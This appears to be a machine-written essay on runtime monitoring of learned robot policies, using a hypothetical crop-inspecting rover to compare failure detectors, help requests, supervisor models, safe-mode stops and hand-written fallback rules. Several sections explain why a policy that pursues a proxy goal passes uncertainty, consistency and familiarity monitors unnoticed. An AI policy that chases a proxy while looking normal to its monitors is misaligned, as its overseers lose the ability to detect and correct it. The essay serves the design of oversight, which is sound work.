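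Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of failure. In the doctoral dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested monitors on robot policies trained on demonstrations. When simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared each situation with those in earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of these successes.

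Agia's own system, Sentinel, looks for failure directly. Part of it, called STAC, uses the fact that these policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap in time. STAC measures the difference D between what the two plans predict for the same moments, and adds these differences up over the run:

η = Σ D(earlier plan, later plan)

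STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful runs stayed below. On the box task, it classified 96% of runs correctly. But a policy can fail with consistent plans, for instance by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In tests designed to produce such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which is given a video of the run and a written description of the task and its time limit. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of these consistent failures, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. For monitoring goals, the video monitor has the advantage that its task description does not come from the policy.

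STAC did much worse in a later comparison. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. The metric was how often a monitor gave a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. STAC scored 0.48, while the paper's own monitor scored 0.91, and 0.90 on tasks it had not trained on. That monitor uses a linear probe to estimate from the policy's internal activity how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the policy falls too far behind schedule.

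These alarms usually came late. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through an episode, 19% of them by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

Even these scores may be too high. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that in many benchmarks successful runs stop early, while failed ones continue to the step limit. In the paper's own runs on one set of LIBERO tasks, the number of times the policy replanned was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. The paper did not check whether other published monitors benefit from this, but one that compares progress with elapsed time easily could. The rover's working days do not end early when it succeeds, so its monitor could not use run length to detect failure.

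### Asking an expert for help

An agent that can recognize its own uncertainty could ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level. Whenever this agent asked for help, an expert agent that had trained with coins in random places chose its next action. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 levels.

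Five methods had the agent ask for help when its action probabilities suggested uncertainty. All five did better than no help, even when requests were rare. However, the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. A detector of anomalous observations did better when it used the agent's internal activity. But asking at random times worked about as well as this detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty methods. Random requests may help because some of them come before the mistake.

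They then trained two programs directly on the altered levels to find out how well help requests could be timed. The program given the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the agent's internal activity, requested help more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Both programs did far better than the other methods.

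Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that such agents miss the coin less often than they would if it were invisible. Still, the result makes an alarm based on the policy's own uncertainty look unreliable. A rover that seeks row ends might pass a cracked panel mid-row without its uncertainty rising.

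Later work such as *YRC-Bench* (2025) also lets the agent take control back from the expert, but an expert must still be available. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes a partial onboard substitute. When a detector classifies the current situation as a known kind of shift, a small "local expert" adds a correction to the main controller's action. Otherwise, the main controller acts alone. The rover could carry such an expert for wet clay, but not for a proxy that nobody had identified. If the designers had identified the proxy, they could have trained the policy to ignore it.

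A better substitute for the rover's learned policy is ordinary software that follows the fixed 30-day route and photographs every panel, so it does not need to know where cracks are likely. If this software drove as well as the learned policy, the designers should use it from the start. Suppose instead that it gets stuck in mud more often and delivers 70% of the value of a good learned policy.

Random requests worked in CoinRun, which is a reason to use the fixed route regularly without waiting for an alarm. If the rover follows that route every tenth day, it completes a round of the farm every 300 days. Over three years, a good rover loses the equivalent of about 33 days' work this way. However, the fixed route ensures that a crack in the middle of a row is photographed within about 300 days, even if the policy ignores it and every monitor fails.

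### Why a proxy-seeking rover looks normal

A rover that visits only row ends can stay within every physical limit, and its successive plans agree. It also seems to be on schedule, because most successful days in training consisted of visits to row ends too.

The rover's surroundings can look familiar too. In the shift that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, distinguishing levels become more common, but they may already have appeared in training. If one simulated farm in 200 had cracks mid-row, the training data for a detector trained on those farms included such cracks. Only their frequency has changed, and the rover would have to visit the middle of the rows to measure it.

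A more sensitive detector would mostly produce more alarms about dust and mud. The monitor needs information about the intended goal from a source other than the policy. Several remedies could help, but each can fail in a different way.

The most direct monitor is an independent measure of the intended outcome. The rover cannot count cracks it never saw, so ordinary software can instead count the panels it has passed. A policy that visits only row ends passes 4% of them. This count would reveal the problem within 30 days, even if every crack so far had been at a row end and the photographs were excellent.

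Coverage is only a proxy for inspection, since a policy might drive along every row with its camera pointing the wrong way. The software should therefore count a panel only if it was fully in view at a suitable distance. The designers should also keep this count out of the training reward, because if the policy were trained to raise it, a high count would no longer be independent evidence that the policy was looking for cracks.

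A second model could watch the policy for drift. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built such a supervisor in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, for language-model agents that answer questions by searching for information. In one example, an agent kept searching for a film after it had found the actress it needed. The supervisor reads the overall goal and the agent's steps, quickly judges whether to intervene, and reasons at length only if it decides to intervene.

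| Supervised system | Supervisor | Change in average score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Untrained | +1.84 |
| One agent | Trained by reinforcement learning | +6.66 |
| Five agents, intervention at every handoff | Untrained | −7.14 |
| Five agents, supervised at every handoff | Trained by reinforcement learning | +5.34 |

With five agents, the untrained supervisor also raised the average number of steps per task from 9.2 to 24.1. A supervisor that intervenes badly can therefore be worse than no supervisor. The trained supervisor did much better, but it learned from questions with known answers. It was also a stronger model than the agents it supervised, which may explain part of the gain.

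The rover's supervisor would have to learn in the same simulator as the policy, so it could learn the same proxy. The designers could reduce this risk by training some policies to seek row ends, cable shadows or the site of the morning's cracks, and teaching the supervisor to recognize them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing detectors on families of anomalies that were not used to develop them. The designers could, for example, leave policies that seek metal posts out of the supervisor's training and check whether it still catches them. The supervisor might still miss a proxy that resembles none of these.

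The designers can also restrict irreversible actions. Ordinary software could stop the rover from entering a flooded lane, climbing a slope that would tilt it beyond 25 degrees or deleting a photograph. They should probably write these limits by hand. The same 2026 study tested an alarm that compared the likelihood of each change in the environment with that of its reverse, but the comparison gave no additional advantage in detecting anomalies. Limits on actions also cannot prevent harm from inaction. Each missed panel is a small omission, but after 30 days the rover can no longer photograph that crack on time.

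Finally, permission to run the learned policy can expire. For example, the 15-minute limit on each satellite experiment applied however well the experiment was going. Spacecraft also use a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives and triggers a recovery procedure if none arrives in time. *E16A Safing Recovery Overview Part 2* (Allbaugh, 1998), a one-page timeline for restoring the Galileo spacecraft to normal operation, includes a step that apparently sets this timer to nine days.

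No message will arrive to renew the rover's permission to keep running its policy, so an on-board test has to control renewal. If the test cannot detect what the policy overlooks, it will keep renewing permission for the wrong goal, and if one of its sensors fails, it may shut down a good policy. The coverage count is a reasonable test because it does not depend on the policy's estimate of where cracks are.

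### When stopping is harmful

In spacecraft, the usual response to a serious fault is safe mode, which turns off non-essential systems while keeping the spacecraft charged, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed 240 of these events on 21 spacecraft. In their simplest model, the chance of going t days without one is

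S(t) = exp[−(t/228)^0.867]

The average gap between events is about 245 days, which means four to five events in three years. The model of recovery times gives an average of 2.3 days per event, for a total loss of about 11 days. That estimate depends on people on Earth diagnosing the fault and restarting the spacecraft. Without them, the first stop would be permanent. The formula for the gaps gives only a 2% chance of reaching day 1,095 without a stop, and an average working life of about 240 days. A rover would have different faults, but it would also need a way to restart.

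A stop can also come at a bad time. Juno entered safe mode while making its 71st close approach to Jupiter, according to SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). Pujari and colleagues studied a proposed Mars orbiter whose electric engines might have to thrust for weeks or months at a time, so each stop could lengthen the mission and use up its safety margins.

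*Rewind-IL* (2026) criticizes common robot fallbacks for stopping the robot or returning it to a fixed position without considering its task. A rover that stops in a wet lane may sink, and one that stops in shade may run out of power. If the rover parks after a hailstorm because the damaged panels look unfamiliar, it stops work when there is most to photograph. Its closest equivalent to safe mode is to park at a charging point on high ground, and it should do this only when it can't safely continue the fixed route.

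### The rover's fallback rules

The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on the response it triggers. Agia's threshold allows a false alarm in up to 5% of successful runs. If each day counts as a run, that is up to about 55 false alarms in three years. The table compares three responses for a rover with the right goal, assuming false alarms occur independently.

| Chance of a false alarm per day | Work lost if the rover stops permanently | Work lost if it stops for one day | Work lost if it follows the fixed route for 30 days |
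|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,075 days | 52 days | 197 days |
| 1% | 995 days | 11 days | 76 days |
| 0.1% | 429 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 58 days | Less than 1 day | 1 day |

A one-day stop is the least disruptive option, but the same policy then resumes with the same goal. Using the fixed route for thirty days is more disruptive after a false alarm, but if the alarm is correct, the route covers the whole farm.

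In practice, false alarms will often share a cause. *Rewind-IL* notes that detectors with a fixed reference can mistake harmless drift for failure, so a dusty lens could trigger the same alarm every day for months. If designers instead update the reference with recent images, the detector could gradually stop flagging a real fault. Designers should therefore not let an unfamiliarity alarm retire the policy.

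The following rules use invented thresholds, which the designers would have to check in simulated missions. Ordinary software applies the rules, and the policy cannot change them.

| Trigger | Response | When the learned policy may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt approaches 25 degrees, or a motor overheats | Stop the wheels, let the motors cool, then back out slowly along the same tracks | The next morning, with that lane closed for 30 days |
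| Battery charge falls below 30% | Drive to the nearest charging point | After charging |
| Images or wheel slip look unfamiliar | Slow down and record the event, but keep working | It continues throughout |
| Every tenth day | Follow the fixed route and photograph every panel | The next morning |
| The policy has covered less than 90% of the panels in 30 days | Follow the fixed route for 30 days | After those 30 days, for one further trial; never after a second failure |
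| The fixed-route software fails on three days in a row | Park at a charging point on high ground | It does not; the fixed route restarts after seven days |

The coverage count must exclude the days when the fixed-route software is driving. Three such days in 30 would add about 10% to the coverage of a policy that visits only row ends. The count also needs to allow for bad weather, because a week of flooded lanes would prevent about 1,170 inspections, or 23% of the farm, and make a good policy fail. The software can extend the 30 days by the time the lanes were closed, but it should determine that time from a rain gauge, not from the policy's decision to stay parked.

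Under these rules, a policy that seeks row ends fails its first coverage test on day 30. The rover follows the fixed route until day 60, then runs the policy, with its memory cleared, for another 30 days. The policy fails again on day 90, and the rover follows the fixed route for the remaining 1,005 days. The rover therefore spends at most 60 days, rather than three years, visiting the wrong panels.

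A good policy might also fail by chance. If it fails one test in a hundred, it has about a 30% chance of failing at least once in 36 tests, and each failure loses the equivalent of nine days' work. The chance of two independent failures in a row is about 0.4% over the mission. But a permanent fault, such as a position sensor that misses every second row, would cause two failures in a row and retire a good policy. The rover would then lose about 30% of its remaining value, compared with all of it if it stopped permanently.

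The coverage rule does not catch a policy that inspects every row but photographs cable shadows instead of cracks. Such a policy would pass every test for three years, and many cracks would appear only in the pictures the fixed-route software took every tenth day.
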